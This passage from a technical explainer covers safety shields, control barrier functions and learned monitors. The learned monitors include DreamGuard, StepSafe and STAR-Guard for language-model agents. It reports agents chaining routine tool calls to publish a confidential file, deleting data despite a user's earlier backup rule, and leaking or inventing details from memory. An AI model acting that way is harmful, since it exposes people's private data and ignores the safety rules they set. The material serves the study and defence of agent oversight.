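- Car ahead, while braking: *v*<sub>f</sub>² ÷ 2*b*<sub>max</sub>

The safe distance is the first plus the second minus the third, or zero if the result is negative. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives example values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, and 4 and 8 m/s² for the two braking rates. With both cars at 20 m/s, the safe distance is

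6 + 0.09 + 53.05 − 25 = 34.1 metres

The formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions, yet it rules out a collision at any earlier moment. The proof assumes that the car ahead brakes harder than the car behind. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when the car behind stops, so checking those two moments is enough.

Without that assumption, the formula can fail. Suppose the car behind travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², the car ahead travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², and both start braking at once. The car behind needs only 6.25 metres more than the car ahead to stop, so a 10-metre gap looks sufficient. But the car behind would gain 12.5 metres in the first 2.5 seconds, so it would hit the car ahead while both are still moving.

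The proof also excludes some physically possible events, such as a comet stopping the car ahead instantly. Within those limits, it reduces the question of whether the car can avoid a later collision to an inequality about present positions and speeds. The car can drive in any way while the inequality holds, and if it starts braking before the inequality fails, it will not hit the car ahead.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) describes how to build this into a car whose main driving software is too complicated to verify. A small decision module tests the inequality, switches control to a simple braking program when the inequality is about to fail, and can return control afterwards. The safety proof then only has to cover the module and the braking program. Researchers still use the RSS distances as a starting point, as in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment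 of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026).

### States with no way out

Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, say a robot is in an inevitable collision state if it will eventually hit an obstacle whatever it does from then on. A car that has braked too late is one example. The definition accounts for how both the robot and the obstacles move.

LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, explains how inevitable collision states depend on speed. At very low speeds, they are almost the same as the states in which the robot is already touching an obstacle. As the speed rises, the region around each obstacle grows with the square of the speed. The region can also extend far from any wall. If a small aeroplane flies into a cave too narrow to turn round in, every state inside the cave may be an inevitable collision state, and so is any state outside from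 which the pilot can no longer avoid entering. A car in a dead-end alley, by contrast, can stop and stay there without hitting anything.

The obstacle's movement mattered in Tempe, where the Uber car was travelling at nearly the speed in the braking example. When its software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car was at most 24 metres from the woman and could not have stopped in time even if it had immediately braked at 7 m/s². But slowing down could still have given her time to walk clear, so the collision may still have been avoidable.

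The remaining states form the safe set, from which the system can still avoid harm forever if it chooses suitable actions. Control engineers call such a set controlled invariant because those actions can keep the system inside it. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) surveys many attempts to use these ideas in autonomous cars.

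### Working backwards on a small grid

When the number of states is finite, a program can find the safe set by starting from the accidents and working backwards. Suppose a car has between 0 and 6 free cells ahead of it and a speed between 0 and 3 cells per step. At each step it moves forward by its current speed, and the driver raises or lowers the speed by one or keeps it the same for the next step. The car crashes if its speed is greater than the number of free cells ahead.

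The program goes through the states in rounds:

1. Mark every state from which the car crashes on the next move, whatever the driver does.
2. Mark every state from which each possible action leads to a crash or a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until a round adds nothing new.

The numbers in the table show the round in which the program marks each state.

| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
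|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 1 | 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Safe |

For example, if the car has a speed of 3 and five free cells, it moves three cells and has two left. Even if the driver brakes to speed 2, the car ends up in a state that the program marked in the second round. With six free cells, braking leads to speed 2 with three cells left, which is safe. Keeping the speed at 3 would lead to a marked state, so braking is the only acceptable action.

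A check that looks one move ahead would find only the six states from the first round and miss the other four. Each round extends the look-ahead by one move. Once a round adds no states, later rounds can't add any either, so the remaining 18 states are safe for any length of time.

In most real problems, the surroundings also affect what happens next. The program then assumes the worst response, marking a state if every action has a possible response that leads to a crash or a marked state.

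### Building a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses this backward calculation to protect a program that learns by trial and error. The calculation produces a shield, a component that blocks or replaces any action after which safety could no longer be guaranteed. In one example, the controller for a 100-litre hot-water tank has to learn to save energy without letting the tank overflow or run dry. Whenever it opens or closes the inlet valve, it must leave the valve in that position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

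The construction has five steps:

1. **Write the rule as an automaton.** For the tank, this records the valve's position and how recently it changed.
2. **Model the surroundings.** Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and not at all when it is closed. It flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. The level can therefore rise by up to 2 litres per second or fall by up to 1.
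3. **Combine the two.** Each combined state pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the model. The tank has 602 combined states, after merging those in which the rule or the model has already failed.
4. **Find the safe set.** The program works backwards and assumes the worst inflow and outflow that the model permits.
5. **Block actions that could leave the safe set.** The shield may give the learner a list of permitted actions, or let the learner choose and replace an unsafe choice.

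The finished shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which the tank can gain 6 litres. From 93 litres, the level reaches at most 99, but from 94 it could reach 100. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of 4 litres for closing the valve, because the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again.

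The table compares the shield with two simpler checks on a request to open the valve. The first tracks the last change but doesn't look ahead. The second looks ahead at the water level but ignores the three-second rule, as if the valve could close again after one second.

| Level | Time since the valve closed | Memory only | Look-ahead only | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 litres | 1 s | Reject | Approve | Reject |
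| 93 litres | 3 s | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 95 litres | 3 s | Approve | Approve | **Reject** |
| 98 litres | 3 s | Approve | Reject | Reject |

At 95 litres, both simpler checks approve an action that could force the controller to choose between an overflow and a forbidden change of the valve, so running them together would not help. The shield rejects the action because the shield looks ahead from a state that includes the relevant past. Its final test is a single-step check of whether the action would keep this combined state inside the safe set.

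Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available, because a state belongs to the safe set only if some action is certain to keep the system in that set. They show that the shield blocks an action only if the environment, behaving consistently with the model, could then cause a violation whatever the learner did next.

In their tests, computing a shield took two seconds or less for the tank, two grid worlds and a simulated car. The car with a shield never hit a wall, while the one without was still crashing at the end of training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar difference when an agent had to cross a grid without slipping into lava. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. With a shield, the agent earned high rewards early and broke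 the rule only a few times. Those violations are consistent with the design, because the shields allowed a risk of 1% or 0.1%.

A shield usually has to stay in place after training. If it silently replaces every unsafe choice, the learner may never learn that those choices were unsafe.

### Control barrier functions

A grid suits a valve that is either open or closed, but a car's speed and position vary continuously. Control engineers often describe the safe set of such a system with a function *h* that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call *h* a control barrier function if the controller can always find an action that satisfies

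rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

In this simple version, α is a positive constant. The condition allows *h* to fall quickly when it is large, but only slowly near the boundary, and not at all once it reaches zero. A system that starts inside the safe set and always satisfies the condition therefore stays there. A safety filter takes the main controller's proposed action and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the condition.

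For cruise control, Ames and colleagues use *h* = *D* − τ*v*, where *D* is the gap to the car ahead, *v* is the follower's speed and τ is the shortest permitted time gap between the cars. Suppose τ is 2 seconds, α is 0.5 per second, the follower travels at 20 m/s and the car ahead travels at a steady 15 m/s. The gap is closing at 5 m/s, so the condition limits the follower's acceleration to

(−5 + 0.5*h*) ÷ 2

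| Gap | *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 | 0 |
| 44 m | 4 | −1.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² |

If the main controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter permits it at 60 metres, holds the speed constant at 50 metres and brakes at 44 metres. The filter intervenes gradually, whereas a shield would switch from approving the action to rejecting it at a boundary.

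The function has to include something the controller can influence directly. The gap alone would not work, because pressing the brake changes the speed first and the gap only later. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) states more generally that a function unaffected by the control input isn't a valid barrier function. Ames and colleagues describe an extended version that can handle such cases by also using the function's rates of change.

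Weak brakes cause a different problem. If the obstacle is stationary and 40 metres away, the rule above demands braking at 10 m/s². A car that can manage only 7 can't comply, even though it could stop in 28.6 metres if its brakes responded at once. Ames and colleagues avoid such impossible demands by building *h* from a backup manoeuvre. They calculate what would happen if the system started that manoeuvre now, and set *h* to the smallest safety margin along the way. For a car that brakes at rate *b* towards a stationary obstacle, this gives

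*h* = *D* − *v*²/(2*b*)

The margin is the distance left minus the distance needed to stop. During full braking, both distances shrink at the same rate, so the margin stays constant and the car always has at least one action that satisfies the condition. The method may still exclude some states unnecessarily. For example, a function based only on braking would exclude a state in which the car could avoid the obstacle by swerving but not by braking.

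### If the model is wrong

All these guarantees depend on a model of what can happen next. If the tank's inflow could reach 3 litres per second instead of the modelled 2, the shield would still permit opening the valve at 93 litres, and the level could reach 102. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) makes a related criticism of RSS, whose equations need correct measurements as well as correct physics. In the braking example, a car that overestimates the distance to an obstacle by 5 metres will start braking 5 metres too late.

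Alshiekh and colleagues accept that a shield needs an approximate model of its surroundings, and argue that this is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on them. But the model can be crude, as long as it includes everything the surroundings might do. It may also include things they never do, and it can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. The tank's shield, for example, works without any information about how the heater uses energy, which the learner has to discover. If an observation contradicts the model, the shield can at least detect that its guarantee no longer applies.

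Another option is to learn the safe set from data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses some of the data to propose a larger safe set and separate data to certify it. The shield uses the new set only if it passes certification. This method reduces the need for a complete model in advance, but it still assumes an initial safe set and an environment with a particular mathematical structure.

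### The price of caution

A model that includes every possibility can make a system too cautious to be useful. If an icy road cut the braking rate in the first example to 1 m/s², the car would need 210 metres to stop instead of 38.6. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* argues that few people would want a car that always kept the distance needed for an icy hill. It proposes dividing road conditions into narrow ranges and proving safety separately for each. The car must then correctly identify which range it is in.

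Caution restricts a system even more when its surroundings are random, because a classical shield blocks every action that adds any chance of harm. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested such a shield on an agent that had to cross a slippery corridor with a pit. The shield allowed only 2% of the agent's choices.

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk, just as the cap on each MCAS command didn't limit the commands' combined effect. In one test, which involved managing a device's power, a shield that limited risk per action allowed everything the agent wanted to do. The agent reached an unsafe state with a probability of 48%, against a limit of 1%.

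Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always enforce a limit on total risk without sometimes obstructing an agent that already complies with it. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each containing a button that is certain to cause harm, and the rule permits a 50% chance of harm overall. A robot is within the limit if it would press the button in only one room, but exceeds it if it would press the button in both. When a robot is about to press the button in one room, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the other. If the shield blocks the button in either room, it obstructs a robot that would have pressed only that one. If it blocks neither, a robot that would press both is certain to cause harm.

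A shield can still keep the total risk within the limit by deciding in advance which button to allow. Heck and colleagues built shields that start with only the safest actions and add others while the total risk stays within that limit. They compared a version that uses the agent's history with one that uses only the current state. The table shows the share of choices each shield allowed when the agent had been trained without regard for safety.

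| Task | Limit on total risk | Classical shield | New shield, current state only | New shield with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 10% | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Slippery corridor | 20% | 2% | 74% | 97% |
| Drone delivery, smaller map | 20% | 21% | 24% | 66% |
| Power management | 20% | 77% | 92% | 91% |

Both new shields kept the risk within the limit in every case. Accounting for history made a large difference in the corridor and drone tasks, because a risk that is acceptable after a cautious start may be too great after a risky one. It made almost no difference in power management, where the simpler shield did slightly better.

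### Computing the safe set

The backward calculation is quick on a grid of 28 states, but the number of states multiplies with every new feature. A vehicle with 100 possible positions and 50 possible speeds has 5,000 states, and two such vehicles have 25 million. LaValle writes that there was no practical way to determine inevitable collision states accurately for realistic robots. In *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014) compute them by enlarging the obstacles in the space of positions and speeds, and give an example algorithm for stationary surroundings. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations are either too cautious or unable to guarantee safety.

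Dividing the problem can reduce the work. In *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2022) have a central coordinator give each vehicle its own stretch of free road. Each vehicle must be able to brake to a halt within its stretch, and the stretches may not overlap. If both conditions hold at the start of a cycle and everyone follows the rules, they also hold at the start of the next. The vehicles therefore never collide, and nobody has to calculate a safe set for all of them together. However, the coordinator needs to know where every vehicle is, which is hard to arrange on a road with human drivers.

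Most of the remaining work can happen before the system starts. Heck and colleagues' history-based shields processed between about 700 and 2,300 queries per second on models with up to 87,000 states, using less than 500 megabytes of extra memory. That is fast enough for many robots, but the tests used small simulated tasks for which the researchers had an exact model.

Preparation is harder when the rules change during a run, for example when a robot discovers new obstacles. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) prepare a separate shield for each possible obstacle and combine the relevant ones as the robot finds them. The preparation took minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. The robot had no collisions. But a two-second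 update would be too slow for the car in the braking example, which would travel 40 metres in that time, more than its stopping distance.

### When every action is blocked

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a single shield always leaves some action available if it starts inside its safe set, but two shields together can block every action. If one obstacle rules out turning left and another rules out going straight or turning right, each shield allows the robot at least one action, but no action satisfies both. Corsi and colleagues therefore remove such dead ends after combining shields, then remove any states that inevitably lead to them, much as in the grid example.

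Barrier functions can run into the same difficulty when the condition requires harder braking than the brakes can deliver. Besides using the backup manoeuvre, a designer can adjust the condition as the system runs. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) does this for cruise control, to handle braking limits that change over time and to reduce unnecessary caution.

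A new obstacle can also put a robot outside its safe set, because the set was calculated without it. Corsi and colleagues prevent this by treating all the space that the robot hasn't yet observed as unsafe. The current shield keeps the robot inside the area it can observe until the software finds a new shield whose safe set includes the robot's current state. They prove that the robot always has a safe action, provided that the obstacles don't move. The guarantee requires the robot to move more slowly, just as a driver in fog must drive slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road they can see.

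## Can a learned monitor keep track of the history?

Every shield and monitor described so far depended on a written rule, but many rules are hard to write down. A person who watches a recording of a robot may see that it moved recklessly without being able to name the speeds and durations that made it reckless, and no list of forbidden commands covers every way an office assistant could misuse a confidential file. Developers can instead train a monitor on examples of safe and unsafe runs, so that it learns which parts of the history matter. Such monitors do use the history, but in most of the tests below, even the better ones missed a fifth to a quarter of the unsafe runs and interrupted a tenth or more of the safe ones.

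### Learning a rule from labelled runs

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) trained a monitor on recorded runs, each labelled only as safe or unsafe. They argue that recognising an unsafe pattern in a recording is easier than demonstrating the right behaviour or assigning a numerical penalty to every action.

Their monitor is a recurrent neural network, which processes a run one step at a time and carries a fixed-length list of numbers from each step to the next. The list starts as all zeros. At every step, the network reads the state, the action and the list, then outputs a probability that this step is safe given what came before, and an updated list. The list serves the same purpose as an automaton's internal state, but nobody assigns meanings to its numbers.

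The network multiplies the step probabilities to get the probability that the whole run is safe:

P(run is safe) = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*T*</sub>

If each of 100 steps scores 0.999, the product is about 0.90. If one of them scores 0.05 instead, the product drops below 0.05. A single bad step can therefore make a whole run count as unsafe, which matches Low and Kumar's definition that a run is unsafe if any stretch of it is. The product also turns one label per run into a score for each step, which standard reinforcement learning can use.

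A second program, the policy, then learns to choose actions based on the current state and the list, so it can be more careful after some histories than others. This is state augmentation with a learned record. Training balances reward against the monitor's scores and increases the weight on safety when the predicted share of safe runs is too low.

Low and Kumar tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, each with a hidden rule about the past. A two-legged walker had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit. In other tasks, a ball or car was allowed to spend at most three of the last 20 steps (15%) outside a safe zone. After training on about 400,000 recorded runs per task, the monitor classified 97% to 99% of runs correctly. The policy learned to earn good rewards while aiming for at least 90% safe runs.

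Without the list, the policy did worse on three tasks, including the walker, but still performed decently on almost all the tasks. The loss was smaller than one might expect, given the proof that a memoryless check must fail on some rules. The policy still learned from the scores of a monitor that had the list, so it could learn which present states tend to follow an unsafe past. For example, a walker that is moving fast now has probably been moving fast for a while. A policy can also satisfy a limit on average speed without the list by never moving fast.

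The labels came from a short script that applied a rule the researchers already knew. The experiment therefore shows that a network can recover a hidden rule from consistent labels. It is weaker evidence that a network could learn a rule that nobody can write down, because people would have to supply the labels, and people disagree and get tired. Labeling 400,000 runs at ten seconds each would take one person about 1,100 hours. The recordings also came from an agent that was free to behave unsafely while it learned, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

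For cars and aircraft, a learned monitor can use the recent past to forecast a violation. A 20-metre gap to the car ahead is more worrying if it was 30 metres two seconds ago than if it was already 20. A forecasting monitor learns from recorded drives or flights how such measurements usually change, and raises an alarm if the predicted value crosses a limit. Like a shield, it looks ahead, but a forecast of what usually happens gives no guarantee about the worst case.

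### Harmless actions, harmful sequence

Language-model agents carry out tasks by calling software tools that search files, send messages or change settings. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each action is routine, but together they publish a confidential document. When the agent proposes the link, the monitor may need the history to tell where the file came from.

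DreamGuard, their monitor, uses the same kind of recurrent network as Low and Kumar's. Before each action, it works in four stages:

1. A small language model converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers.
2. The recurrent network combines these with its summary of the run so far, and predicts what the summary will be after the action.
3. From that prediction, it computes one score for immediate harm and another for harm that is building up.
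4. The software combines the first score with two running averages of the second, then passes, holds or blocks the action.

The second score is trained to rise before the harm. Its target is 1 at the harmful step and at the step before, about 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 earlier than that. The combination lets several weak signs add up. Leaving out the weights that DreamGuard applies, signals *a*, *b* and *c* give

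1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)

so signals of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.4 produce a combined score of 0.69.

Lin and colleagues set the alarm thresholds using safe runs. They take the highest score each run reaches and choose a threshold that only a fixed share of the runs exceed. Counting by run matters because one false alarm is enough to interrupt a run, and a small chance of a false alarm at every step adds up.

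| Test collection | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs interrupted | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 27 ms |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 34 ms |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 23 ms |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 16 ms |

The monitor's training data and thresholds both came from other SafetyDrift runs. SafetyDrift is the only one of the four collections designed around hazards that build up slowly. On the other three, the same thresholds produced roughly three to eight times as many false alarms, so the calibration holds only for runs that resemble those used to set it. The best result also comes from a small test. Every rate in that test is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests 27 safe and 27 unsafe runs, and 96.3% would then be 26 out of 27.

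The checks were faster than those of two other monitors that use a language model to reason about each action, which took 5 to 19 seconds per check on the same tests.

### What the history contributed

To find out what each part contributed, Lin and colleagues removed parts of DreamGuard and retested it on ASSE-Security.

| Version | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Full monitor | 77.2% | 9.8% |
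| No summary of the past | 100% | 73.7% |
| No prediction of the next state | 76.1% | 25.4% |
| No running averages | 70.1% | 10.9% |

The monitor in the second row came closest to judging each action on its own, because it received only the task, the current observation and the proposed action. It caught every unsafe run, but it also interrupted nearly three-quarters of the safe ones. Adding the history helped mainly by letting the monitor approve actions that were harmless in context. The proof about memoryless checks predicts this trade-off.

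The comparison uses only one threshold for each version. A higher threshold might have given the single-step version many fewer false alarms, but it would have missed some hazards. ASSE-Security also consists mostly of immediate hazards, where the history should matter least, so the result is weak evidence of how much memory helps with hazards that develop slowly.

In a live test, Lin and colleagues attached several monitors to an agent that ran on GPT-5.1. DreamGuard kept 35 of 48 dangerous cases safe, compared with 9 without a monitor. The agent still completed 47 of 52 harmless cases, down from 49 without a monitor. With TS-Guard, the agent completed the same number of harmless cases, and 32 dangerous cases were kept safe, three fewer than with DreamGuard.

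### How early should a monitor step in?

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard usually intervened before the first harmful action, by 3.6 steps on average, and Lin and colleagues consider this a strength. *StepSafe*, however, treats very early alarms as errors. If nothing in the run yet points to a hazard, the monitor would have been just as likely to interrupt a harmless run, and its alarm counts as a success only because this run later went wrong.

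The StepSafe monitor is a language model that reads the access policy, the earlier records and the proposed action. It writes out its reasoning, then chooses whether to continue, ask for clarification or stop. Training scores each choice by its timing relative to the first sign of danger, the first unsafe action and the last chance to prevent the harm.

| Moment in the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
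|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sign, or in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the first sign until the unsafe action | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the unsafe action, with harm still to come | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After it, before the last chance | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last chance | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The reinforcement learning stage used 3,184 runs with about 22,000 labelled steps. GPT-5.6 wrote the labels and a second model checked them, so the monitor learned from a language model's labels of when a risk becomes visible. People don't fully agree on such moments. When Lin and colleagues had two annotators mark the first harmful step in three of their collections, the two chose the same step in 80% to 88% of cases.

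The tests covered 4,033 runs from five collections, four of which had timing labels. The table compares two sizes of the monitor with earlier open monitors and with general-purpose models that received the same instructions.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| New monitor, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| New monitor, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 25.2% |
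| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |

ShieldAgent let the fewest unsafe runs through because it flagged almost everything. The new monitor balanced catching unsafe runs against raising false alarms better than the other open monitors did, but GPT-5.6 Sol beat both of its versions on both measures. Special training has made small monitors useful, but they don't yet outperform a large model that follows instructions without that training.

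These false alarm rates would be a serious problem where hazards are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 runs were unsafe, the smaller monitor would stop about 7 of them in time but also interrupt 198 of the 990 safe runs, so fewer than one interruption in 25 would be justified. Some interruptions would only be questions to the user, which are less disruptive than blocking a task.

To reduce false alarms, *StepSafe* has the monitor write short rules during training that explain why recurring alarms were mistaken. The software keeps a rule only if the rule clears at least half of the sampled false alarms and none of the known violations it is tested against. Adding these rules lowered the share of safe runs that were interrupted from 22.9% to 20.0%. In the final version, the monitor first stepped in at the last chance to prevent the violation, or one action before it, in 59% of unsafe runs. It stepped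 in earlier than that in another 20%, and too late or not at all in the remaining 21%.

It is less clear how much of this depends on the history. The main ablations varied the training method and the data but left the monitor's access to earlier records in place. The training data also included 512 unsafe runs, each paired with a harmless run that was identical until the unsafe action and then differed in one detail, such as the recipient. These pairs teach a monitor to examine the current action closely. To test whether the monitor uses the history would require pairs in which the same action follows two different histories.

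The main results do not include the monitor's delay. It is probably much slower than DreamGuard because it can write up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) before each verdict.

### A rule that the agent has read and not applied

Sometimes the relevant part of the past is an instruction. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user states a safety rule, talks about other things for a while and then resumes the task. In one case, the user asks the agent to back up a file of experimental data before deleting it. After 84 messages on unrelated subjects, the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file, without mentioning the backup.

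They built 103 such scenarios involving email, money, files and similar matters, and ran each in four versions. The versions varied in whether about 6,000 tokens of conversation separated the rule from the final request, and whether that request repeated the rule. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of runs in three of the versions, and in 12.4% of runs in the fourth, which had the long conversation and no reminder.

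Shen and colleagues' stricter measure, GHOST, counts a case only if the agent completes the task safely with the reminder and unsafely without it. The rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5 (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%) and ranged from 6.8% to 27.8% across seven models. The rule was still in the conversation the agent received, so keeping a record of the past is not enough, because the agent also has to apply the relevant part at the right moment.

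Their remedy, STAR-Guard, keeps the rule outside the agent:

1. When a user's message arrives, a language model determines whether it contains a lasting safety rule. If so, the model writes down what the rule covers, what triggers it and what it requires, in a form that software can check.
2. When the user later starts or resumes a task, a language model selects the stored rules that apply and adds them to the request.
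3. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the call with those rules and with the actions so far.

If the agent tries to delete the file without a backup, the software makes the backup, checks that it worked and then allows the deletion. A backup of a different file doesn't count. If the user has forbidden the deletion altogether, the software blocks it.

With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions, and its share of safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. Results from a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, show what each part contributed.

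| Version | Completed safely | Completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| Reminder only | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| Check before each tool call only | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| Both | 81.2% | 1.9% |

The 515 runs, none of which failed, were five repetitions of each of 103 scenarios. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate is below about 0.6% if the runs were independent, but the limit is closer to 3% if repetitions of a scenario tend to turn out alike. Every scenario also used a rule of the form "do this before that" with one clear target, which suits the check well. Shen and colleagues do not report how long the checks take or how often they block a permitted action, for example after a user has withdrawn a rule.

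### When the agent's own memory causes harm

Giving an agent more memory can also make it less safe. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at a medical practice that stores notes about a patient with diabetes. Later, another diabetic patient asks about medication. The software retrieves the first patient's notes because the subject matches, and the agent includes them in its reply, even though nobody has attacked the system.

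In a real mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations accumulated for agents with and without memory because the emails grew more numerous and more sensitive. Counting violations over time would therefore not show whether memory caused them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues instead froze the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested each frozen copy with the same 40 requests. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent with memory responded unsafely, a memoryless agent responded safely to the same request, and the unsafe content matched something retrieved from memory.

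For most of the eight memory designs tested, this rate rose as the memory filled. On two invented streams of office correspondence, designs that searched widely through old material reached about 30% to 50%, while a design that kept only recent messages mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the earlier interactions changed some rates, but the overall rise remained, so the content of the memory mattered more than its order.

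Summaries also caused problems. In one example, the software merged two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which appeared in neither original email.

Agents that keep their notes in plain files showed a similar rise. The researchers filled these notes with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated material, and violations became more frequent in all seven combinations of model and platform. Each combination was tested on only 20 tasks, so a rate of 10% means two failures.

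The rates don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use, because the researchers picked many of the test requests after at least one design had failed on them. The automated judge also flagged too many violations. A human reviewer audited 855 pairs of responses and confirmed 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the rates equally at every memory size and so cannot create an upward trend. Their own audit gives some reason to doubt this. The judge wrongly flagged 112 responses from agents with memory but only 35 from memoryless ones, often because it mistook harmless material for a leak. The judge may make this mistake more often as memory fills, because there is more harmless material to misread.

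The reviewer's own labels avoid this problem. The reviewer marked 177 of the 855 responses with memory as unsafe (21%), and 83 of those without memory (10%). This is good evidence that memory roughly doubled the violations among the audited requests, though it doesn't show how the rate changes as the memory grows.

The harmful material has to be retrieved before the agent can repeat it, so a monitor has a chance to catch it first. The researchers trained one to examine the request and the retrieved items before the agent responds. It caught 97% and 98% of the violations on the two invented streams, but its other scores imply that about half of its alarms were false on one stream and three-fifths on the other. False alarms need not be very disruptive, since the software can drop the suspect item or have the agent respond without its memory. The same over-cautious judge decided what counted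 as a violation in this test.

### Two memories with different jobs

An agent can act on what is in its memory, such as a patient's notes or an old address, while a monitor uses its memory to judge the agent's next action. More memory for the agent can create hazards that more memory for the monitor can help detect. The claims that more memory makes agents safer and that it makes them more dangerous can therefore both be true.

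The agent and the monitor should also discard different information. In the medical practice, the agent would be safer if it could not retrieve one patient's notes while writing to another. The monitor would still need a record of whose notes the agent had opened, but not of their contents.

Keeping the memories separate also protects the monitor from the agent's mistakes. If a monitor relies on the agent's summary of a run, and the summary leaves out a file the agent opened, the monitor misses that file too. Fred Schneider's requirement that a program be unable to alter its monitor's state also applies here. STAR-Guard maintains this separation by storing the user's rule as soon as it arrives, before a long conversation can obscure it.

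### Learned monitors and written rules compared

Learned monitors and written rules fail in different ways.

| | Learned monitor | Written rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Cases nobody listed, if they resemble the training data | Only what the rule and its basic tests describe |
| Guarantee | Error rates measured on past runs | Detects every violation of the rule, if the inputs are right and complete |
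| Explanation | A score, or reasons in ordinary language | The exact steps that led to the verdict |
| Correction | Add examples, retrain and test again | Edit the rule |

The best argument for a learned monitor is that it can cover cases an automaton can't. Whether a colleague may see a document can depend on what the document says, why they want it and what someone agreed to last week, and an automaton can't interpret the text of an email. But it is hard to know in advance which cases a learned monitor will cover. DreamGuard's false alarms on unfamiliar collections show how quickly its performance can change.

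The monitor's thresholds come with a limited statistical guarantee. If new safe runs resemble the calibration runs, the share that trigger an alarm should stay near the chosen level. But the calibration uses no unsafe runs, so the guarantee doesn't cover how many hazards the monitor misses.

Written rules are easier to audit than learned monitors, because an investigator can replay a trace through an automaton and find the step that changed its state. The numbers in a recurrent network's summary of the history can't be interpreted this way. A StepSafe verdict is easier to follow than those numbers because it names the violated constraint and can cite an earlier record, which an investigator can look up. But a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the cited record caused the verdict.

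STAR-Guard combines the two approaches by using a language model to write a rule and ordinary software to enforce it. A user could read and correct the stored rule, which nobody can do with a list of unlabelled numbers. The software enforces the rule exactly, but the language model can still overlook a rule or mistranslate it, as the models that translated traffic law sometimes did.

A developer can also run both a written check and a learned monitor, and allow an action only if it passes both. The pair catches everything that either would catch alone, but it also raises the false alarms of both. If one interrupts 5% of safe runs and the other 20%, together they interrupt between 20% and 25%. A sensible division is to use the written check for irreversible actions that someone can define exactly, such as deleting a file without a backup, and to have the learned monitor ask a question where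 the hazard depends on meaning.
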